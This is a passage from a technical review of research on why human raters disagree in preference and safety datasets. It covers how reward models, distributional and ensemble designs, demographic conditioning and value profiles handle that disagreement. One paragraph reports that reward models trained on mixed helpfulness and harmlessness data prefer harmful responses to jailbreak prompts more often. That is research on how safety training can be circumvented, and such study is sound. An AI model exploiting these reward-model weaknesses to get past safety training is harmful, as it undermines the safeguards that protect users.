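In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual raters' answers in two datasets to find out what the hidden context is in practice. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four raters compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had at most a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in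 HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
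| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

These percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and when three of them coded 50 more from each, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of about 0.59).

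Still, most of the disagreement concerns style or unclear prompts, and a declared moral value would not settle it. One prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses had 356 and 53 words, and no principle about fairness or harm determines which is better. A written rule favouring short answers would settle it, but the best length depends on what the reader wants to know. When someone writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", it makes more sense to ask what they mean than to consult a value.

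Values matter more for refusals, for example when one response lists acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other says there are none. How common such cases are depends on which prompts the developer collects. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, while the HelpSteer2 sample contained no disagreements over safety refusals. A declared value is therefore likely to resolve more of the disagreement in safety data than in ordinary chat data.

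### Equal confidence on agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one with majority labels and the other with every rater's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher in each test pair.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
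|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were almost as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on divided pairs. Training on all labels lowered confidence on both kinds of pair, but confidence still did not distinguish them.

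The models did not learn to predict from the text which pairs would divide people. The Bradley–Terry formula alone does not explain this failure. It can't represent the cause of a split, but it can represent an even split with a score gap near zero. Ni and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier also had trouble predicting which chatbot answers would divide people.

Language models acting as judges have the same weakness. With a standard judging prompt, a judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the agreed ones. When raters disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

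### Scores with a mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. In their simplest design, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the score follows a normal distribution. If the scores of two responses are independent, then

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here σ is meant to measure how much the score varies with the hidden context. It would not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

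They tested the design on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters compared half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The model didn't know which question a rater had answered. To measure the hidden context, the researchers calculated

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average σ²)

which is the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model detected that the combined data followed two standards. The mixture also had a cost for ordinary reward models. One trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response above the safe one on 4% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. With the combined data, the figure was 25%. In this case, the developer knows the hidden context and could give it to the model as an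 input, as reward models with a written principle do.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training so that their model learns from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. They also allowed the two scores to be correlated, because raters tend to judge similar responses similarly.

### Scores in categories

The other design in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper divides the scale into fixed scores and predicts a probability for each. With ratings from 1 to 5, the model can put half of its probability on 1 and half on 5. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would peak at 3, even if no rater chose 3. Zhang and colleagues trained a five-way classifier of this kind directly on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

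They then compared how well each design detects divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy is how often a model's preferred response matches an individual rater's choice.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
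| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the best Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 on each dataset. It lost no accuracy on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 the five-way classifier lost about two percentage points. The best model, which scored 0.648, still gets wrong about 35% of comparisons between a divided pair and an agreed pair.

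The classifier learned from ratings of individual responses, which many preference datasets lack. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), training a categorical model only on winners and losers pushes winners towards the top of the scale and losers towards the bottom. This happens because moving some of the winner's probability from score k to k + 1 can never reduce its chance of beating the loser. A mediocre response that beat a bad one can therefore end up with a top score.

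The paper's remedy is to label some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" and to concentrate each response's probability in the matching part of the scale. This changed average benchmark scores by less than one point, so its main benefit is that reward scores have an absolute meaning. The quality labels don't show how much raters disagree about a response.

### Why choices alone don't reveal the variance

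*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a related problem with models that predict a mean and a variance. Suppose two responses have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. The formula predicts that raters choose the first 76% of the time. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by ten doesn't change this prediction, nor does adding the same constant to both means. Pairwise choices therefore can't show whether a standard deviation is 1 or 10. This problem doesn't affect the ratio r², because rescaling multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

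A single comparison also doesn't show which response is divisive. Standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.2 give the same 76% as two standard deviations of 1, because only the sum of their squares matters.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchor labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). This gives two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

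σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, then μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but σ = 2, so people disagree more about that response.

This works if the anchor labels vary between people in the same way as the raters' choices. In the experiments, however, these labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. Each response got one overall score, which the researchers compared with the thresholds. Such labels contain no human disagreement, so the learned variance may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the text.

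Some of the gain from anchors on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, may come from imitating a strong judge. When trained on MultiPref with a small DeepSeek model as the judge, the anchored model reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% without anchors and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. But on PPE-P, a test of human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%. The anchored model did better on PPE-P when trained on HelpSteer3, with a Brier score of 0.246 against 0.267. Fang and colleagues tested whether the model recovers the true variance, but only in simulation.

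### Ensembles that match the votes

A developer can also represent disagreement with several ordinary reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score the first response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 75% of raters prefer the first response, three of four equally weighted models should score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

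A small ensemble is enough in principle. If a developer could copy the complete preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points. But nobody observes complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt. In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and adjust the weights after each addition.

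Ensembles of up to eight reward models were tested on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models in place of human votes. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single reward model that always sides with the majority. That error is easy to beat because, on a pair with a 60–40 split, always siding with the majority gives a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model that correctly predicts 60% has an error of zero. The advantage of an ensemble is that each member ranks responses consistently, so a developer can use each one to train a separate language model with its own point of view.

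These points of view need not belong to any real group of raters. For example, one population might be split evenly between people who rank three responses a, b, c and people who rank them c, b, a, and another between b, a, c and c, a, b. Every pair of responses splits 50–50 in both populations, so the same ensemble is perfectly calibrated for both, even though half of the second population ranks b first and nobody in the first does.

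Asking raters to pick the best of three would distinguish these populations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for scores that follow a joint normal distribution. Best-of-three choices can reveal how people's scores for different responses are correlated, which pairwise choices can't do even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to predict what someone will like from what they liked before therefore needs more than anonymous pairwise choices, such as best-of-three choices or a record of which rater made each choice.

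### Distributions with several peaks

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, to avoid choosing the shape of the distribution in advance. A language model encodes the prompt and response. A small network then turns random noise into a set of scores in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives samples that can form several clusters.

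The human ratings often look clustered too. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale (0 to 4 in this paper), 28% of responses had ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. With only three to five raters per response, some of these gaps will be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues compared their samples with the human ratings of each response. Their main baseline predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower numbers are better.

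| Rating | Measure | Diffusion model | Same distribution for every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein distance | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Helpfulness | Sum of absolute differences | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein distance | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness | Sum of absolute differences | 1.006 | 0.994 |

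The diffusion model scored best on all three measures for helpfulness, but for correctness it scored worse on two of them than a baseline that ignores the response. The exception was Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart the ratings are, so the model seems to place its predictions in roughly the right region of the correctness scale without getting the share of each rating right.

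The model's samples formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed more. On helpfulness, the samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Separate clusters are therefore weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

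## Adding demographic data about the raters

A model trained on soft labels predicts how the raters in its training data would split, but those raters may differ from the people a developer cares about. If the model also learns P(y|x,d), the label distribution among raters with demographics d, the developer can reweight the groups to match another population, as in the earlier example of raters who hold values A and B. This correction works only if P(y|x,d) also holds for people who never rated anything, and studies have produced conflicting results on whether models can learn that.

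### How demographic data enter a model

The simplest method is to write the demographics as text. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, put a short description of the rater before each comment, such as a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree, and trained RoBERTa to predict that rater's score. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) also tests combining the demographics of all an item's raters in one string to predict how much they will disagree. A large language model can use such a description without training on raters' labels, in which case it relies on what it learned about the groups in earlier training.

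Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Each attribute value, such as "woman" or "aged 25 to 34", gets its own embedding. The model averages a rater's embeddings and combines the result with its numerical representation of the text. A rater ID can have an embedding too, which the model learns from that person's labels alone.

A third method gives each group its own layer in the network. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses one text encoder for all raters. A layer for the rater's group transforms the encoder's output, and a separate final layer for each rater produces the label.

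### Known raters and new raters

If researchers test such a model by holding out only items, the model has trained on other labels from the same raters, so the test measures how well it predicts a known rater's label on a new text. Holding out raters measures how well it predicts the labels of people whose labels were not in the training data.

A rater ID can help a model predict the labels of known raters but not new ones, and the same is true of any other input that happens to identify one person. Predicting known raters is enough for a developer who wants to fill in missing labels from a fixed panel. A reward model or safety classifier that should reflect a wider public has to predict new raters, because almost nobody in that public has labelled anything.

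### Opposite results from one dataset

Fleisig et al. and Orlikowski et al. used the same data, in which 17,280 US raters scored 107,620 online comments for toxicity. Most comments have five raters, and a typical rater scored about 20 comments. The raters also gave demographic details and answered questions about their experiences online.

Fleisig and colleagues found that adding demographic data about the raters clearly improved predictions. The table shows the average error in predicting one rater's score, on a scale from 0 to 4, and in predicting the variance among raters' scores for a comment.

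| Information about the rater | Error for one rater's score | Error for the variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| ID | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

They trained a second model to guess which group a comment targets, so that they could predict how members of that group would rate it. The error in predicting those members' average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

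However, Fleisig and colleagues held out comments but not raters. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one rater, so the best model in the table had nearly enough information to identify individual raters. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A model given only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also had an error of 0.79. On average, 31 raters shared each combination of those three answers, although the number varied widely. Some of the differences may also be due to chance in training, since a model given only the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, worse than a model given nothing about the rater.

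Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding demographic data did not significantly improve accuracy. Using 5,002 of the raters, they compared a model without group layers, a model with group layers and a control that assigned raters to groups at random. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 for women, and 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6 for men. Age, education and sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

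Orlikowski and colleagues connect this result to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size call a comment toxic. A survey of a few thousand people would easily detect this difference, but knowing someone's group would raise the chance of guessing their label correctly from 50% to only 55%.

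The two studies also made different comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues compared demographics with no information about the rater. Orlikowski and colleagues added demographics to a model that had already trained on about 17 labels from each rater. Demographics could be a rough substitute for information about an individual rater and still add nothing to a model trained on that rater's labels.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) instead blame the design in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that there are too few labels to properly train a separate final layer for each rater, and that using one demographic attribute at a time is too coarse.

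### When a rare profile works as an ID

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested models on both known and new raters. They combined five datasets that rate the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of chatbot conversations. The data contain 147,297 labels from 2,614 raters, or about 56 per rater. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. The model received the text either alone or with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID, or both. The main results are averages over 30 training runs.

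With known raters, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks, but IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to IDs made no substantial difference. With new raters, demographics and IDs each gave at most a negligible gain over the text alone. The model had never seen the new raters' IDs, so these could not help, but demographics could have, since new raters often share attributes with raters in the training data.

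To explain the difference, the researchers separated known raters with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. Demographics helped mainly with the unique raters and gave no consistent gain for the others. If only one rater is a man in his late seventies with a doctorate, that description identifies him. The model can learn his personal habits from it and may then wrongly expect them from the next man who fits the description.

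This could also explain part of the gain that Fleisig and colleagues found. However, the two studies' results for rater IDs differ, and adding IDs made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions slightly worse. They suspect that their language model made poor use of an arbitrary number. The later study also had more than twice as many labels per rater from which to learn what each ID meant.

Adding rater IDs also brought the predicted label distributions closer to the real ones, mostly on texts that divided raters. For a fixed panel, a developer can therefore predict disagreement better by learning each rater's habits than by asking for demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues caution that all their raters were American and that they studied only four attributes.

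### Group effects that individual predictions hide

Demographic effects can be real and still be too small to notice in predictions about individuals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split a rater's label, where 1 means offensive and 0 means inoffensive, into three parts:

y = c(x) + δ(x,d) + ε

Here c(x) is the share of all raters who find text x offensive, δ(x,d) is the shift for raters with demographics d, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Demographics can help a model estimate δ but not ε. If ε varies independently between raters with variance σ², it adds σ²/n to the squared error for the average of n raters.

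Suppose σ² is 0.2 and demographics reduce the model's own squared error by 0.01. For one rater, the improvement is small next to an unavoidable error of 0.2. For the average of 81 raters, the unavoidable error is only about 0.002, so the same improvement is easy to see.

Wang and colleagues measured the size of these effects in three datasets, including DICES. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among an item's raters, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups. Oesterling and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fitted rules separately to each demographic group in DICES. A rule that appeared in only one group's model often gave the same labels as a different rule in another group's model.

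The next table shows results for nine language models that Wang and colleagues prompted without training them on raters' labels. The last column shows results when the models received a demographic profile and had to reason about how it might matter for the text.

| What the models predicted | Measure | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's label | Balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.8% |
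| Share of a demographic group | Correlation with true share | 0.269 | 0.301 |
| Share of all raters | Correlation with true share | 0.434 | 0.543 |

None of the raters appeared in these models' training data, so the models could not have used the profiles to identify individual raters. This makes the gain for demographic groups better evidence for demographic conditioning than most results with raters seen in training, although the gain is small.

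Another possible explanation for the larger gain for all raters is that changing the profile makes the model's answers vary. Without a profile, a model that always gives its most probable answer predicts the same label for everyone, which implies a share of 0% or 100%. Varied answers can improve the estimated share even if the model knows little about the groups. The models also overestimated agreement when asked directly for the share of raters who would be offended. They put it below 10% for 37% of items without profiles and 26% with profiles, while the true share was below 10% for 17% of items.

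*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more demographic attributes to the prompt can lower a model's agreement with human raters.

### Real and shuffled profiles

Shuffling demographic profiles among raters can show whether a model uses the content of the profiles. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, did this with a hate speech dataset of about 50,000 comments, holding out both comments and raters. To find out when demographics help, they also trained small classifiers on 1,400 random splits of the data for each of two labelling schemes.

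The gains tended to be larger when raters agreed in the training data. When the labels included an "unclear" option, the gains were also larger if raters disagreed in the test data. Cai and Zafarani's explanation is that group patterns are easier to learn from consistent training labels, and that there is more variation for those patterns to explain when raters disagree about the test items. The gains were also slightly larger when the test raters' combinations of attributes had appeared in training.

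The table compares two of their designs on a split with these favourable conditions. The scores are AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

| Design | Text only | Shuffled profiles | Real profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| B | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 |

In design A, only the real profiles helped, so the model had learned something about demographics that applied to new raters. But design B did much better even without demographic data, so improving how the model processes the text helped far more than adding profiles.

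Cai and Zafarani therefore suggest using demographics only when the text leaves the model unsure. Their model adds a demographic correction r to the text model's raw scores:

z = z_text + αr, where α = σ((u − τ)/T)

Here σ is the logistic function, and u is the entropy of the text-only prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold τ sets how uncertain the prediction must be before the correction takes effect, and T sets how gradually this happens. With τ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, a prediction with u = 0.2 gets 5% of the correction, and one with u = 0.9 gets 98%. For new raters, this raised the AUROC of BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, from 87.1 to 87.4.

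### Newer models and their test raters

Several models from 2025 and 2026 have larger reported gains from demographics, but mostly on known raters. Zhang and Çöltekin train demographic embeddings to be similar for raters who give a text the same label and different for raters who disagree. The table compares this method with a text-only model trained on majority labels, using F1 scores (here out of 1) for predicting individual raters' hate speech labels.

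| Text encoder | Text only | With demographics |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 |

The gain in the first row is large mainly because the text-only model there is unusually weak. The gain almost disappears with the other two encoders. On a second task, rating toxicity, demographics added between 0.03 and 0.16.

Zhang and Çöltekin held out texts rather than raters for testing. Of the 2,316 raters in the hate speech data, 2,315 appeared in training, so at most one test rater was new. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test raters were new, but the published scores combine results for new and known raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), which uses specialised sub-networks for different perspectives, also allows some raters to appear in both training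 and test data.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute. Its training also penalises errors in the predicted variance of an item's labels. On DICES, its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with the real disagreement, and it did better than prompted language models and other neural networks. It gave the most weight to race and age.

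This result doesn't show that demographics help with new raters, because the paper's abstract doesn't specify whether the test raters were new. A correlation of 0.75 is also possible without demographic data. Kohli's soft-label classifier, which received only the text, reached an entropy correlation of 0.771 on DICES conversations. The two figures come from different measures and test set-ups, so they don't show which model is better. A fairer test would compare DiADEM with the same model trained on shuffled profiles, using raters that neither version had seen.

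### Age, ethnicity and culture in safety ratings

The effect of demographics on safety ratings is easier to study with many raters per item. In 2025, Rastogi and colleagues published DIVE, a dataset in which 636 people rated the safety of about 1,000 AI-generated images. About 32 raters judged each image, and the dataset includes their age, gender and ethnicity.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed DIVE and seven other datasets. They used a regression to separate how unsafe an item seems in general from how strict each rater is, and then checked how much of the difference in strictness between raters can be explained by demographics. In DIVE, age, gender and ethnicity explained 8.9% of that difference.

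They then added each rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey. Adding zones improved the regression's fit over demographics alone in six of the eight datasets, and explained a further 4.6% of the differences in strictness on average across all eight. DIVE was an exception, perhaps because all its raters lived in the UK or the US, although they were born in many countries.

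These results suggest that group differences extend beyond the particular people in the datasets, because the regression allows for individual differences between raters. But Saakyan and colleagues did not use the regression to predict the labels of raters left out of the data.

To test whether language models could predict how different cultures would judge an item, they divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They fine-tuned two models and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict each group's majority verdict. In the one dataset with verdicts from all four groups, no model consistently beat a baseline that always answered "unsafe".

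Saakyan and colleagues therefore recommend stratifying by culture, which means recruiting real raters from each cultural group. They estimate that a developer who left out a group would miss its safety concerns on about 10% of items. They count an item toward this figure if exactly one group probably has a majority for "unsafe". In one example, all five raters from one group objected to a comment about the Catholic Church, while none of the eight from another did.

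The 10% estimate is rough because the method accepts groups with only three raters. If two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe, the method gives a 69% probability that most of that group would agree. If all three raters in the only other group call it safe, the combined probability that just the first group objects is 64%. This is above the 50% threshold, so the item counts, even though the result depends on two people's votes. With a threshold of 70%, the estimate falls to about 3%. Moral values predict safety labels better than demographics do, according to earlier work that Saakyan and colleagues cite, but they are more expensive to collect.

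### Privacy

The rare profiles that help a model recognise known raters also make those raters easier for other people to identify. Anyone who knows that a person took part, and knows their age, race and education, may be able to find all of that person's labels. Rater IDs require no demographic data, but they link everything a person labelled, and a series of judgments about hate speech can reveal political views.

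Fleisig and colleagues propose asking about online habits and opinions instead, which is less intrusive than asking about sexual orientation or gender identity. But these answers can reveal demographics even if the developer removes the demographic questions. The social media sites someone uses may indicate their age, for example, and other answers could reveal race or gender if groups tend to answer differently. The three questions that matched the full demographic profile in Fleisig and colleagues' experiments still included race.

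Collecting less detail is safer. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a method that needs only each rater's group membership. But broad groups can hide differences between their members, such as those between recent immigrants and people whose families have lived in a country for generations.

According to *GRASP* (2023), raters for DICES and another safety dataset gave consent before describing themselves and could choose "Prefer not to answer" for every demographic question. This option protects raters, but those with the most to fear from disclosure may be the most likely to choose it. Fleisig and colleagues note that where a group faces persecution, its members may be unable to identify themselves safely. A model may then have the least data about the people hate speech endangers most. Even developers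 who keep demographics out of the model need some of this data to check whether its errors affect one group more than others.

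## Describing raters by their values

Demographics are only a rough guide to what someone values. If values cause much of the disagreement over contested labels, a description of a rater's values should help a model more than demographics do. Few datasets contain such descriptions, so *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer each rater's values from their past labels and describe them in a short text called a value profile. The paper compares these profiles with demographics, and with the past labels themselves, as a basis for predicting new labels.

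### Writing and reading a profile

The method uses two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes some of a rater's labels and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs that could explain them. For someone who rated chatbot conversations, the list might include a high tolerance for offensive language and a focus on intent. The decoder takes this list and a new item and gives a probability for each possible label.

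Sorensen and colleagues randomly divided each rater's labels, using one part to write the profile and the other to test the predictions. They fine-tuned the decoder, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main results) untrained, partly because training it together with the decoder might have led it to write profiles that the decoder could use but people couldn't read.

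The comparison decoders received the rater's demographics, up to 32 of the rater's past labels, or nothing about the rater. None of the test raters appeared in training, so a rare combination of demographics could not identify a rater from the training data. However, a profile requires at least two labels from each new rater, whereas demographics require none.

### Usable information

The decoder's loss on a label is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the rater's actual answer. The usable information in a description of raters is the drop in average loss on held-out labels when the decoder receives that description:

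usable information = loss without the description − loss with it

The measure counts only what this particular decoder can extract. A true description that the decoder misreads contains no usable information.

The two invented prompts from the first section show what it measures. On both, 34% of raters say "unsafe", but only on prompt 1 does the share depend on their values (10% for holders of A, 90% for holders of B). A decoder that doesn't know a rater's value can do no better than predict 34% for everyone, which gives an average loss of

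−0.34 log₂ 0.34 − 0.66 log₂ 0.66 = 0.925 bits

On prompt 1, a decoder that knows the value can predict 10% or 90%. Its average loss is the same for both groups:

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

The value therefore contains 0.456 bits of usable information about prompt 1, roughly half of the original uncertainty. It contains none about prompt 2, where the loss stays at 0.925 bits. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using the measure on single items this way to find how much of a disagreement comes from values.

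### Past labels, profiles and demographics compared

The experiment covered six datasets. The table shows the loss without any information about the rater, followed by the usable information in each kind of description. The figures are in nats, which use natural logarithms, so the 0.456 bits from prompt 1 would be 0.316 nats.

| Dataset | Loss without rater information | Demographics | Value profile | Past labels |
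|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Hate speech | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 0.852 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 1.838 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| PRISM (preferred chatbot answers) | 0.684 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

The first four datasets each have more than 30,000 labels. On all four, past labels were the most informative, and profiles kept 71 to 94% of the information in those labels. The last two datasets have fewer than 10,000 labels each, too few for a reliable ranking.

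Demographics were almost useless for hate speech and chatbot safety, where a single past label contained more usable information (0.016 and 0.025 nats) than all the demographics together. The hate speech data are a sample of the toxicity dataset on which Fleisig and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion to Orlikowski and colleagues. With new raters, 18 demographic and survey answers raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.7%, while value profiles raised it to 74.8%. This supports Orlikowski and colleagues' doubts about demographics.

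OpinionQA is the exception because its "demographics" include political views. Self-reported ideology alone contained 0.091 nats of information and party 0.069, while sex, race, region, income, education and marital status contained at most 0.004 each. Ideology is much closer to a declared value than to a demographic fact. It helped because the questions were political. On hate speech, political affiliation added only 0.001 nats.

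Even the best descriptions leave most of the uncertainty unexplained. Profiles removed about 12% of the loss on OpinionQA, 11% on hate speech and DICES, and 34% on ValuePrism. Some of the remaining loss comes from raters who would answer differently if asked again, and some from the decoder's mistakes. On PRISM, the only dataset of the kind used to train reward models, no description removed more than 3%. This fits the earlier finding that raters of chatbot answers often disagree about length and format.

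The encoder also has to be good enough. When smaller Gemma models wrote the profiles, predictions on DICES were slightly worse than with no profile. All the models in the experiment came from the Gemma and Gemini families.

### Calibration with and without values

Sorensen and colleagues plotted the decoders' predicted probabilities against the observed frequencies and found them well calibrated. They report similar calibration for decoders that received demographics or past labels, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one description of raters over another.

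Predictions can become more useful without becoming better calibrated. On prompt 1, predicting 10% for holders of A and 90% for holders of B is no better calibrated than predicting 34% for everyone, but it separates people who will answer differently. Usable information measures that advantage. The plots also combine all profiles, so they don't test whether predictions are calibrated within each group.

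The good calibration seems to come from fine-tuning. Gemma was less well calibrated when it was only prompted. The instruction-tuned version (the kind used in chatbots) was more accurate than the base model on five of the six datasets, but the base model had a lower loss on four because it was better calibrated. A developer who puts a value profile in an ordinary chatbot's prompt shouldn't expect the calibration that the trained decoders had.

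The researchers also checked whether the decoder responds to the meaning of a profile. For each item, they took two profiles that led to very different predictions and asked Gemini to match each prediction to its profile. One item was about choosing not to get a vaccine. The decoder gave a 94% chance of "immoral" for a profile that put the collective good first and a 92% chance of "moral" for one that stressed individual liberty. Gemini matched 80 to 96% of the pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test used the most divergent of 100 profiles, so it is weak evidence about smaller differences.

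A decoder can also produce a label distribution by averaging its predictions over many profiles. This is the first section's sum over values, with profiles in place of v. Sorensen and colleagues used 100 profiles per item to predict how often two raters would agree. On hate speech and moral judgments, the predictions correlated significantly with actual agreement but explained less than 20% of its variance. Some of the unexplained variance is due to chance, because each item had only about five raters.

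### A few shared profiles

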